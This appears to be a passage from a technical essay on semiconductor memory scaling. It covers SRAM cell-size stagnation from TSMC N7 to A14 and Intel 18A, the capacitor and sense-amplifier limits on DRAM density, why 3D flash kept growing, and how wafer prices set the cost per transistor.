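Logic tolerates variation between transistors better than SRAM does. A logic gate with an unusually weak transistor usually switches only a little late, and a signal passes through many gates, so slow and fast ones partly cancel out. Designers can therefore plan logic around something closer to the average transistor, whereas an SRAM cell has to work with the worst combination of transistors among hundreds of millions. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) calls threshold variability the most important barrier to small cells with a high yield.

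This barrier is still a matter of cost. According to the 2019 paper on trapped charge, random fluctuations become as large as the average values at a channel area of about 10 square nanometres, and today's transistors are far larger.

### The minimum operating voltage

A memory cell tolerates less noise as the supply voltage falls, but the random differences between its transistors stay the same. Every memory therefore has a minimum operating voltage, below which its worst cells fail. According to *A 256kb 9T Near-Threshold SRAM With 1k Cells per Bit-Line* (2018), writes fail at low voltage because the access transistors can no longer overcome the inverters, and reads become likely to change the cell's contents. Smaller access transistors make reads safer but make write failures more likely.

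Larger transistors would vary less and lower the minimum voltage, so a chipmaker must choose between a smaller cell and one that works at a lower voltage. The choice affects the whole chip because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, and logic could often run at a lower voltage than the SRAM needs. Some chips use a separate, higher-voltage supply for the memory cells. TSMC presented such a dual-rail memory for its 2-nanometre process in 2026, and the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) gives its density as 37.4 megabits per square millimetre.

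Designers can also change the voltages briefly during a read or write. Lowering the wordline voltage during a read weakens the access transistor, so it is less likely to disturb the cell. Pulling the bitline below ground during a write strengthens the transistor. The circuits that make these changes, called assist circuits, let smaller cells work, but they take up space beside the cells, and weakening the access transistor slows reads.

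### Why logic could drop fins

TSMC's transistors from N16 to N3 carry current through upright fins of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. Each transistor has a whole number of fins. More fins carry more current but make the cell taller.

Designers of logic cells started with several fins per transistor and reduced the number over successive nodes. This was one of the main ways they shortened cells while the pitches barely shrank. Taller fins made up for some of the lost current. James wrote in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that by N3, transistors were down to a single fin and the fins could not get any taller.

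The densest SRAM cells had only one fin in each of their six transistors well before that, and a transistor needs at least one. In *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, Fukuzaki says SRAM began to lag behind logic in 2018 because logic stayed close to its old trend by removing fins, which SRAM could not do. Reading a cell also calls for a pull-down transistor stronger than the access transistor, but with one fin each they have the same width, so these cells depend more on assist circuits. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), faster SRAM cells can have two fins in four of the transistors and one in the other two. These cells take up more area.

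Other parts of the cell are also hard to shrink. An SRAM cell contains both n-type and p-type transistors (which conduct at high and low gate voltages respectively), and the gap between the two types limits how far the cell's height can shrink, according to Chip Scale Review (2020). In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Gopi Ranganathan of the design-software company Cadence blames the slow progress at 2 nanometres on the difficulty of printing very narrow transistors, contacts and connections with good yields.

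MediaTek, which designs phone processors, presented a comparison of several kinds of cell at the 2026 International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), as reported in *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). From N5 to N2, logic area fell by 40 percent, less than the 48 percent that TSMC's claims imply. The fast version of the six-transistor cell shrank by only 2 percent, and on N3E it was slightly larger than on N5. An eight-transistor cell shrank by 18 percent. Its two extra transistors read the bit without disturbing it, which removes the conflict between reading and writing but takes up more area.

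MediaTek also built a ten-transistor cell that packs 22 to 63 percent more bits into the same area than the standard eight-transistor cell. It has a more even balance of n-type and p-type transistors, and two cells fit together into a rectangle with ten of each type, which suits the layout rules for ordinary logic. A cell with more transistors can thus be smaller, so cell area depends on layout as well as transistor size. The comparison does not cover the smallest six-transistor cells, and at 0.5 volts the new cell was 16 percent slower than the eight-transistor cell.

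### Cell areas from N7 to A14

The table gives the area of the smallest SRAM cell at each node. The ceiling is 1 divided by that area, which is the density the cells would reach without surrounding circuits.

| Node | Volume production | Bitcell area (µm²) | Ceiling (Mb/mm²) | Macro density (Mb/mm²) | Share filled by cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 0.027 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 68% |
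| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 0.021 | 47.6 | about 33 | 70% (assumed) |
| TSMC N3B | end of 2022 | 0.0199 | 50.3 | about 35 | 70% (assumed) |
| TSMC N3E | late 2023 | 0.021 | 47.6 | about 33 | 70% (assumed) |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 0.024 | 41.7 | about 29 | 70% (assumed) |
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | 0.021 | 47.6 | 38.1 | 80% |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 0.021 | 47.6 | 38.1 | 80% |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 | above 58.8 | – | – |

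The N7 figures come from Jones, and the cell areas for N5, N3B and N3E come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The approximate macro densities are also WikiChip Fuse's estimates, converted here from binary megabits (1,048,576 bits each) to millions of bits. They correspond to cells filling 70 percent of the block at every node.

SRAM density was already falling behind logic density before 2020. From TSMC's N7 process to N5, SRAM cell density rose 1.29-fold, while TSMC claimed a 1.84-fold increase for logic. N3B added another 5 percent, but this gain was lost in N3E when TSMC relaxed the process to make it cheaper. Intel's SRAM cells were still shrinking at that time, but more slowly than before. WikiChip Fuse estimates that each new Intel cell used to be 0.5 to 0.6 times the area of the previous one, but that the Intel 4 cell was 0.7 to 0.8 times the area of its predecessor.

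TSMC's next reduction in SRAM cell size is due with its A14 process. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports from the company's conference paper that the cell measures less than 0.017 square micrometres, which would make it the smallest SRAM cell in the world. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates that the cell would be more than 19 percent smaller than N2's, "if achieved". That caution is reasonable because, according to Semiconductor Engineering, SRAM in wide use has tended to fall short of figures published in advance.

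If TSMC reaches 0.017 square micrometres, cell density will have risen by a factor of 0.021 ÷ 0.017 = 1.235 from 2020 to 2028. That is a doubling time of 8 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.235, or about 26 years. The target is "below 0.017", but even a cell of 0.0165 square micrometres would only reduce the doubling time to 23 years. Nearly all of the gain comes between N2 and A14, where SRAM cells improve by about the same factor as logic (1.23). The 26-year figure therefore averages a long standstill and one ordinary step, and it would be a poor guide to the years after 2028 if more such steps follow.

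### Conflicting reports about N2

TSMC's N2 has a memory cell of 0.021 square micrometres and a macro density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, according to a paper on the memory that TSMC published in February 2025. Many articles say that N2 already has a smaller cell, of around 0.0175 square micrometres. That figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, which also gave a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre. The article appeared before TSMC presented N2 at the IEDM conference in December 2024, and it cited the forthcoming conference paper. But that paper gave no cell size, only a graph of the density of complete arrays.

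The mistaken number was probably inferred from the density. Tom's Hardware listed N3E at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre with a cell of 0.021 square micrometres. If the cell had shrunk in proportion to the rise in density, it would measure 0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38, or 0.0176 square micrometres. That calculation assumes cells fill the same share of a memory block at every node, and Jones had warned that they do not.

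TSMC's figures are consistent with a memory cell that did not shrink on N2. The cells fill 80 percent of the memory block on N2, and TSMC says memory on N2 is 1.1 times as dense as on the previous node. Cells of the same size would have filled about 73 percent of the block on that node. The gain in density came from shrinking the circuits around the cells.

*Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) quotes TSMC's explanation of how its N2 process fits more memory cells on each bitline. Idle cells on a bitline leak current, and the sense amplifier has to detect the selected cell's current against that leakage. Shen and colleagues note that at low voltage, 255 idle cells together can leak about as much current as the selected cell conducts. TSMC's fin transistors limited a bitline to 256 cells. N2 uses nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin horizontal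 ribbons of silicon, giving a better ratio of on-current to leakage. A bitline can therefore serve 512 cells, so the memory needs fewer sense amplifiers and write circuits per bit. The longer bitline has more resistance and capacitance, which makes the cells at its far end harder to write, and TSMC had to add circuits there to help.

IEEE Spectrum reports that Synopsys, which sells chip designs and design software, announced an SRAM of the same density using the previous generation of transistors, although it ran at less than half the speed. Nanosheets therefore seem to have been necessary for combining this density with high speed, but not for the density alone, which also suggests that the surrounding circuits played a role.

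Even if the surrounding circuits took up no space, N2's memory would be only 1.25 times denser. Any further increase would require smaller cells or more than one layer of them.

### Intel 18A

Intel's 18A node has the same cell area and maximum macro density as N2. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*, had put Intel well behind, at about 31.8 megabits per square millimetre. It calculated density from Intel's cell area but assumed that cells filled only as much of the block as in older designs, which is the reverse of the N2 mistake. Intel's own paper, presented at the same conference as TSMC's, confirmed the higher density.

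Intel and TSMC reached this density differently. IEEE Spectrum reports a density gain of up to 23 percent for Intel and 12 percent for TSMC. Intel shrank its cell to 0.88 times the area of its predecessor, which accounts for a gain of about 14 percent. But the predecessor was larger than TSMC's, so in 2025 Intel reached the cell size that TSMC had reached in 2020. Intel's faster cell shrank further, to 0.77 times its former area, and now covers 0.023 square micrometres.

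Nanosheets also solve part of the fin problem. In the Intel paper quoted by LaPedus, Xiaofei Wang explains that nanosheets can have any width, and that the access and pull-down transistors in the same cell can have different widths. Designers can therefore choose the ratio between them that gives the lowest operating voltage, and Intel no longer has to weaken the wordline during reads. The wiring on the back of the chip, which helped shorten Intel's logic cells, does little for the memory cell. Wang reports that putting the power connections inside the memory cell would make it significantly larger.

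### The effect on a whole die

When logic shrinks and memory does not, the same chip design shrinks less at each node. Suppose a die of 100 square millimetres is 60 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 10 percent analog circuits, and only the logic improves, by a factor of 1.6 per node. After n nodes, the density of the whole die has risen by

1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 1.6ⁿ + 0.4)

| Nodes | Logic (mm²) | SRAM (mm²) | Analog (mm²) | Whole die (mm²) | Total density gain | SRAM's share |
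|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 37.5 | 30 | 10 | 77.5 | 1.29 | 39% |
| 2 | 23.4 | 30 | 10 | 63.4 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 30 | 10 | 54.6 | 1.83 | 55% |
| No limit | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 2.5 | 75% |

The first node makes the die 1.29 times denser, the second adds a factor of 1.22 and the third a factor of 1.16. Even if the logic took up no space, the SRAM and analog circuits would still cover 40 square millimetres, so the total gain cannot exceed 2.5-fold. The limit is lower for chips with more memory. Shen and colleagues write that SRAM takes up as much as 70 percent of the area in some AI accelerators, and shrinking the logic could make such a chip at most 1.43 times denser.

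TSMC calculates chip density differently from the table. Its figure of 1.3 for N3E is a weighted average for a chip that keeps its area and fills the freed space with more logic. The table assumes that the design stays the same and the die shrinks, in which case the density of TSMC's standard mixture, which is half logic, rises only by a factor of 1.23. A customer who wants a cheaper version of an existing chip should therefore expect a smaller gain than the advertised one.

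WikiChip Fuse considered a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. The SRAM would take up 17.6 percent of the die on N16, 22.5 percent on N5 and nearly 30 percent on N3.

After its first step, the table understates the gains in memory density and overstates those in logic. The 100-square-millimetre die would shrink to 77.5 on N3E, as in the table. On N2, density improves by a factor of only 1.2 for logic and 1.1 for memory blocks, so the die would measure about 68.5 square millimetres, and SRAM would cover 40 percent of it. If memory blocks on A14 improve as much as their cells, the die would measure about 57.5 square millimetres, and SRAM would cover 38 percent. Memory's share of a fixed design would then stop growing after N3E, partly because SRAM has begun to improve again and partly because logic now improves so slowly.

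## Why has DRAM density growth slowed?

DRAM cells have kept shrinking since 2020, unlike the SRAM cells on processors. But the number of bits per square millimetre in the densest chips on sale now takes five to six years to double, whereas the capacity of a DRAM chip used to double every one and a half to three years. The main obstacle is the capacitor that stores each bit. It has to hold nearly the same charge even as the cell shrinks, because the chip reads a bit by detecting that charge on a long wire.

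### Reading a cell

Like SRAM cells, DRAM cells sit in a grid of wordlines and bitlines, but each has only one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor is charged to store a 1 and empty to store a 0.

To read a cell, the chip first sets the bitline to half the supply voltage, V/2, and disconnects it. It then raises the wordline, which switches on the transistor and connects the capacitor to the bitline. Charge flows between them until both are at the same voltage. Call the capacitance of the cell Cs and that of the bitline Cb. If the cell held a 1, the total charge is Cs × V + Cb × V/2, and it spreads over a combined capacitance of Cs + Cb. The bitline therefore ends up above V/2 by

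ΔV = (V/2) × Cs ÷ (Cs + Cb)

If the cell held a 0, the bitline drops by the same amount.

Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put the capacitance of a cell at 6 to 7 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads) and that of a bitline at more than 30. Taking 6.5 and 30, and the 1.1-volt supply of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, gives

ΔV = 0.55 × 6.5 ÷ 36.5 = 0.098 volts

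A full capacitor, which holds about 40,000 electrons, moves the bitline by about a tenth of a volt. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares that bitline with an idle neighbouring one still at half the supply voltage, and drives the two apart until one is at the full supply voltage and the other at zero. The cell is still connected, so this also rewrites the bit that the read destroyed.

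Robert Dennard of IBM, who later worked out the scaling rules for transistors, invented the one-transistor cell in 1967, but at first nobody had a practical way to read its small signal. Intel's early DRAM used three transistors per bit instead. According to Patel and colleagues, the one-transistor cell took over only after Mostek combined it with a sense amplifier in a 16-kilobit chip, which led the market by 1977.

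Random differences between the transistors in a sense amplifier cause an error, which Woo and colleagues put at a few tens of millivolts. If the error is larger than the signal, the amplifier reads the wrong bit. The error grows as the transistors shrink, for the same statistical reason as in SRAM. Some chips measure the error before each read and cancel it, but this takes time, and measuring for too long overcorrects.

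If a manufacturer halves the cell's capacitance to 3.25 femtofarads, the signal drops to 0.55 × 3.25 ÷ 33.25, or 54 millivolts. With an amplifier error of 30 millivolts, the margin falls from 68 millivolts to 24.

The designer could restore the signal by cutting the bitline in half, which halves its capacitance. But each sense amplifier would then serve half as many cells, so the chip would need twice as many amplifiers. Cells already fill only a little more than half of a DRAM chip. A chip with weaker capacitors therefore loses density to the extra amplifiers, even if the cells themselves get smaller.

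### Leakage and refresh

Charge leaks out of a cell through the transistor, the surrounding silicon and the capacitor's own insulator, so the chip has to refresh the cell (read and rewrite it) before the signal becomes too small to detect. Let I be the leakage current and Vmin the smallest signal that the amplifier can detect. Following the derivation by Woo and colleagues, a cell that starts at the full supply voltage lasts for

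t = (Cs ÷ I) × [V/2 − (1 + Cb ÷ Cs) × Vmin]

The part in square brackets is how far the cell's voltage can fall before a read fails. Halving Cs shortens the retention time in two ways, because the cell holds less charge and a read fails after the cell loses a smaller share of it. The example cell would need refreshing 14 times as often if Vmin is 50 millivolts, or about 3 times as often if it is 30 millivolts. The chip refreshes each cell every 32 to 64 milliseconds, and Patel and colleagues report that refreshing can already use more than 10 percent of a DRAM chip's power.

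### The 6F² layout

Engineers describe the area of a memory cell in multiples of F², where F is the smallest feature size, roughly half the distance from one line to the next. In 2007, DRAM makers switched from an 8F² cell to a 6F² cell, a one-time change that increased density by a third at the same feature size. They are developing a 4F² cell, but none of the three main manufacturers (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) sells one yet. Since 2007, they have therefore had to shrink cells almost entirely by reducing F.

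Each new DRAM node used to shrink dimensions by about 30 percent, which doubles density, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM Scaling Challenges Grow* (2019). The steps have since become much smaller. Manufacturers name their recent nodes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, in that order (Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ), where the 1 stands for a feature size, F, between 10 and 20 nanometres. TechInsights, which takes chips apart, measured F at 12.5 to 13.1 nanometres for 1b, as reported in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025). The industry had originally meant to reach 11 to 13 nanometres at 1z, two nodes earlier, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

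An earlier article, Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, found that dimensions at the 1z node were more than 92 percent of those at the previous node, and projected similarly small reductions up to 1c. Shrinking dimensions to 92 percent increases density only 1.18-fold.

The "6" in 6F² has also become approximate. In Samsung's 1b chip, the wordlines are 32.6 nanometres apart and the bitlines 37.6, so a cell covers 1,226 square nanometres. With F at 12.5 nanometres, that is 7.8F².

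### Capacitors 100 times taller than they are wide

A capacitor's capacitance is proportional to the area of its plates and the permittivity of the insulator between them, and inversely proportional to the insulator's thickness. According to Choe, manufacturers have already thinned the insulator to 6 or 7 nanometres, and raising its relative permittivity above 50 would require new materials. Even with a relative permittivity of 50 and a thickness of 6 nanometres, a flat capacitor covering Samsung's entire 1b cell would have a capacitance of only 0.09 femtofarads, about a seventieth of what the cell needs.

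Manufacturers therefore build capacitors upwards, etching a deep, narrow hole and coating its wall with a conductor, an insulator and another conductor. According to Patel and colleagues, today's capacitors are about 1,000 nanometres high and tens of nanometres wide, with height-to-width ratios approaching 100 to 1.

Each shrink raises the ratio of height to width. If the diameter falls by 10 percent, the height must rise by 11 percent to keep the same wall area (π × diameter × height), so the ratio rises by 23 percent. A deeper hole needs a thicker mask to protect the surrounding material during etching, and a thicker mask is harder to pattern accurately. The hole also has to stay straight all the way down, and its coatings have to be even from top to bottom. The coatings don't get thinner as the hole narrows. Neighbouring capacitors at 1b are only about 35 nanometres apart, so 6 nanometres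 of insulator on each side of a hole takes up about a third of that distance.

At the 20-nanometre node, Samsung staggered its capacitors in a honeycomb pattern, which left room for wider ones and raised capacitance by 21 percent with the same insulator. Even so, capacitance has gradually fallen. Choe put it below 10 femtofarads at 1z and 1a and expected it to fall to 5 or 6 at 1c, although manufacturers wanted to keep it above 6 or 7. The feature size at 1c is already down to about 11.3 nanometres, and Jung, Min and Kim (2026), in *NOVA*, conclude that 6F² cells cannot keep enough capacitance below 10 nanometres.

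Finer printing alone does not solve the problem. Samsung began using extreme ultraviolet light for DRAM at 1z and SK hynix at 1a, while Micron waited until 1γ. Micron still kept pace in density, which suggests that printing was not the main limit. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM*, Micron's 1α chip was the densest in the industry when it came out. At 1b, Samsung's 16-gigabit chip covers 36.68 square millimetres and Micron's covers 36.78. Samsung's cells are about 8 percent smaller, but Micron made up the difference by using less space for the surrounding circuits.

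Micron also says it is keeping the 6F² cell for now because limits on shrinking the capacitor undermine the cost advantage of the more compact 4F² layout, according to DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026).

### Narrower wires and closer rows

The wordlines and bitlines shrink along with the cells. If both the width and the height of a wire fall by 10 percent, its resistance per length rises by 23 percent, and cells at the far end of a wordline switch on later. Woo and colleagues write that wordline resistance is approaching the limit beyond which the chip can't meet its read and write times. Shorter wordlines would help, but, like shorter bitlines, they need more circuits per cell.

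Rows that are closer together also disturb one another. Each time the chip switches a wordline on and off, cells in the adjacent rows can lose a little charge. If a program accesses one row many times between refreshes, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect called rowhammer. The usual defence is to refresh the neighbouring rows early, which takes time and power.

These problems make one another worse. A smaller capacitor makes the cell more sensitive to leakage and disturbance. It also requires a more accurate amplifier, even though shrinking leaves less room for one. DRAM makers therefore can't keep shrinking cells at the old pace by accepting lower capacitance.

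### The density of chips on sale

Density has still risen at every node. The table covers low-power DRAM, the type used in phones, because density varies between types of DRAM even on the same node.

| Node | Year | Chip type | Density (Gb/mm²) | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2016 | LPDDR4X | 0.189 | – |
| 1y | 2019 | LPDDR4X | 0.237 | 1.25× |
| 1a | about 2021 | LPDDR5X | 0.341 | 1.44× (two nodes) |
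| 1b | 2023 | LPDDR5X | 0.447 | 1.31× |
| 1c | 2026 | LPDDR6 | 0.59 (estimated) | 1.32× |

The densities for 1x and 1y come from Choe, who examined the memory in Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones, and the others from Ahmad and colleagues. From 1x to 1b, density rose 2.4-fold in about seven years, a doubling time of 5.6 years. From 1x to 1c, it rose 3.1-fold in ten years, a doubling time of 6.1 years. Both periods start with Samsung's first 1x chip of any type, so the doubling times would be somewhat shorter if the low-power version came a year later.

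The estimate for 1c is less certain than the rest. Ahmad and colleagues derived it by comparing graphics memory from two companies. SK hynix's 1c chip is 1.33 times as dense as Samsung's 1b chip, but part of that gain could reflect differences between the companies. Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* also claims more than 30 percent more bits per wafer for the same step. The year given for 1c is when SK hynix presented its LPDDR6 chip, but the node is already used in products. TechInsights' *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) describes a 1c DDR5 chip taken from a memory module.

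The density gain per node has not fallen since 2016, so DRAM's slowdown mostly happened by around that year. The slowdown also seems unlikely to reverse soon. Tsai (2026), in *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap*, reports that Samsung plans to begin volume production of its next node, 1d, at the end of 2027. If 1d again increases density by a factor of about 1.3, density will keep growing at roughly the present rate.

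Comparisons between types of DRAM can be misleading. Samsung's prototype LPDDR6 chip stores 0.360 gigabits per square millimetre, 19 percent less than its LPDDR5X on the 1b node. Ahmad and colleagues think both were made on the same node, and attribute only about 5 percent of the LPDDR6 chip's area to extra circuits that the new standard requires. Graphics memory, which needs larger circuits for its high speed, is usually about 70 percent as dense as LPDDR5X.

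Manufacturers sometimes use the space saved by smaller cells for purposes other than storing more bits. For HBM4, Samsung moved from the 1a node to the 1c node and used some of the freed area to fit four times as many vertical connections. Jung and colleagues note that stack capacity did not rise from HBM3E to HBM4 despite the newer node.

### Conflicting estimates of the slowdown

Published estimates of DRAM's current doubling time range from about three years to ten, mainly because they measure different things over different periods.

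| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Bit density | Peak years, 20th century | 100× per decade | 1.5 years |
| Patel and colleagues | Bit density | Decade to 2024 | 2× | 10 years |
| Adrian (2025), in *Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends* | Density of prototypes | 1999–2023 | 10× in 11 years | 3.3 years |
| Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* | Capacity per chip | Before 2014 | 4× in 3–6 years | 1.5–3 years |
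| Ma and Patterson | Capacity per chip | Since 2014 | 4× in over 10 years | Over 5 years |
| Low-power chips, 1x to 1b | Density of products | 2016–2023 | 2.4× | 5.6 years |

Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, describe the sharpest slowdown, from a hundredfold density gain per decade to a twofold one. The twofold figure is too low for leading chips, whose density had already risen 2.4-fold between 2016 and 2023. Patel and colleagues also point out that 16-gigabit chips, first sold in volume eight years earlier, were still the most common in 2024, but a chip can become denser without gaining capacity. SK hynix's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip shrank from 52.61 square millimetres on the 1a process, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, to 37.98 on 1b, a 1.39-fold rise in density.

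The hundredfold figure may be too high for density. Patel and colleagues give a doubling time of 18 months for both density and capacity per chip, but the two grow at the same rate only if chips stay the same size. In the early decades chips also got larger, as Moore's 1975 accounting showed, so capacity grew faster than density.

Adrian's article, published on a circuit-board supplier's website, argues that there has been no real slowdown. A graph of feature sizes on a linear scale always seems to flatten out, it points out, because halving from 100 to 50 nanometres is a much larger drop than halving from 20 to 10. On a logarithmic scale, the article finds that the feature sizes of prototypes presented at ISSCC, the chip-design conference, follow a nearly straight line from 1999 to 2023.

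A straight line fitted to 24 years of data can hide a slowdown near the end, although the criticism of linear graphs is fair. At tenfold growth every 11 years, density should have risen 4.3-fold from 2016 to 2023, but in products it rose 2.4-fold. The article also reports that feature size halves every seven years. Samsung's feature size shrank from 18 nanometres at the 1x node to 12.5 at 1b over the same period, a rate at which halving takes 13 years.

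Prototypes are also a poor guide to when products improve. By Adrian's figures, the largest capacity shown at ISSCC grew only eightfold between 1995 and 2014, much slower than the growth Ma and Patterson report for chips on sale, probably because prototypes were years ahead of the market in 1995 but not later. After 2014, capacity doubled in eight years, which is growth of 9 percent a year, less than the 11 percent Adrian gives for the earlier period. The article mistakenly puts the later rate at 32 percent and argues that growth sped up.

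Ma and Patterson, both at Google, start from the 8-gigabit chips that appeared in 2014 and find that a fourfold increase in capacity takes more than ten years. This is close to the growth rate of product density, although capacity also depends on chip size. For example, TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* reports that Micron reached 32 gigabits on the same 1β node as its 16-gigabit chip, mainly by making the chip much larger, while density rose only slightly. Chips can't keep growing without becoming too expensive, so capacity and density tend to grow at similar rates over a decade or more.

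The best estimate is therefore a doubling every five to six years since 2016, which is faster than the twofold gain per decade but slower than the prototype trend. Doubling now takes two to four times as long as it did for capacity before 2014, although density alone probably slowed by less.

DRAM is no longer falling behind logic by much, because TSMC's logic density has doubled only every 5.7 years since 2020, about the same rate as DRAM. Measurements of actual chips do not support the wide gap that Patel and colleagues describe, in which logic density grows 30 to 40 percent every two years and DRAM density doubles once a decade. DRAM fell behind mostly in an earlier period, when it had already slowed but TSMC's logic density was still doubling about every two years.

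### Why flash memory kept growing

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, did not slow down in the same way. Ma and Patterson report that its capacity still doubles every three years. The densest flash chips presented at the ISSCC conference in 2021 passed 10 gigabits per square millimetre, according to the Japanese news site PC Watch. In 2026, SanDisk and Kioxia presented a chip there that stores four bits per cell and reaches 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. A version that stores three bits per cell reaches 29. These figures imply a doubling time of roughly three years, depending on how many bits per cell the 2021 chips stored.

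Flash makers achieved this by adding layers of cells, which doesn't require finer printing. A flash cell stores charge inside its transistor, so it needs no separate capacitor. The manufacturer deposits a stack of layers, etches holes through many of them at once, and forms a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. The SanDisk and Kioxia chip has 332 layers, and TechSpot's *Micron's 2027 roadmap* (2026) lists flash with more than 400.

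The individual flash cells are large by DRAM standards. Choe measured distances of 125 to 132 nanometres between holes in recent flash chips, more than three times the distance between bitlines in 1b DRAM. The new chip averages only 0.11 gigabits per square millimetre in each of its 332 layers, a quarter of the density of 1b DRAM's single layer. Since each flash cell holds four bits, each layer has only about a sixteenth as many cells per square millimetre as 1b DRAM. But the whole stack holds 84 times as many bits per square millimetre as the DRAM.

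Flash cannot replace main memory, because a read takes microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds and repeated writing wears out the cells. DRAM makers would like to stack cells in layers as flash does, but a DRAM capacitor already uses the height above its cell. They would have to lay the capacitors on their sides, where each one takes up much more area. Jung and colleagues report that stacked DRAM would need at least 30 layers just to match the density of 1b DRAM, and that DRAM makers' most advanced prototypes have five.

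## Are transistors and memory bits still getting cheaper?

Transistors have hardly become cheaper since about 2020, after decades in which the cost of making one fell by a fifth or more every year. Ordinary DRAM was still slowly getting cheaper until a shortage in 2026 reversed several years of price declines. The price of HBM, the stacked memory that AI processors use, was rising even before the shortage. Memory now makes up most of the component cost of an AI chip, so memory prices matter much more to AI than transistor prices.

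### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Foundries usually sell chips by the wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across that holds dozens or hundreds of dies. The cost of a transistor follows from the price of the wafer:

Cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × transistors per die)

A denser node puts more transistors on the same wafer, but the wafer also costs more. Cost per transistor falls only if density and yield (the share of dies that work) together rise by a larger factor than the wafer price. For decades they did, by a wide margin. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell 20 to 30 percent a year as a result.

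TSMC does not publish wafer prices, and outside estimates vary a lot. *Breaking Down the Cost*, a post on the Techovedas blog (a weak source), puts an N7 wafer at about $10,000 in 2020. The Information Network, a market research firm, put N5 at $13,495 in 2020, N3 at $19,865 and N2 at about $25,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*. The research institute Epoch AI uses median prices of $17,500 for N5 and $20,000 for N3 in 2024 and 2025. For N2, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives an unofficial figure of $30,000, while TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that N2 costs only 10 to 20 percent more than N3.

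The table combines these prices with the density gains TSMC claims for logic alone and for its standard mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits, assuming that yield stays the same.

| Step | Wafer price | Price increase | Cost per transistor, logic only | Cost per transistor, mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5, 2020 prices | $10,000 to $13,495 | 1.35× | −27% | −10% |
| N5 to N3E, each as the newest node | $13,495 to $19,865 | 1.47× | −8% | +13% |
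| N5 to N3E, 2024–2025 prices | $17,500 to $20,000 | 1.14× | −29% | −12% |
| N3E to N2, low estimate | $20,000 to $22,000 | 1.10× | −8% | −4% |
| N3E to N2, middle estimate | $19,865 to $25,000 | 1.26× | +5% | +9% |
| N3E to N2, high estimate | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.50× | +25% | +30% |

N2 has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E and 1.15 times the density for a mixed chip. If an N3E wafer costs $20,000, an N2 wafer must cost less than $24,000 to make logic transistors cheaper, and less than $23,000 to make a mixed chip cheaper per transistor. Some of the estimates of N2's wafer price are above these limits and others are below them.

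The two rows for N5 to N3E differ because one uses N5's 2025 price and the other uses its 2020 price. A customer choosing a node in 2025 would compare that year's prices, and N3E was then the cheaper way to buy transistors. But this was partly because N5 had become more expensive since 2020, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. A mixed chip on N3E offered no saving per transistor over N5 at its 2020 price.

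Yield can change the result, especially for large chips. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer, increased over 3X* reports that customers pay for the whole wafer, including the dies that don't work, although TSMC may compensate them if yield falls 10 to 15 percent short of its target. If defects land at random with a density of D per square centimetre, the probability that a die of A square centimetres has none is e^(−A × D). Suppose a new node has 0.2 defects per square centimetre and the old one had 0.1. For a phone processor of one square centimetre, the yield falls from 90 to 82 percent, which raises the cost per working transistor by about 10 percent. For an AI processor die of eight square centimetres, the yield falls from 45 to 20 percent, and the cost more than doubles. Chip designers reduce this loss by selling dies with the faulty sections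 switched off. Defects also become rarer as a node matures, so a node that is expensive at launch may be economical two years later.

### The dispute over cost per transistor

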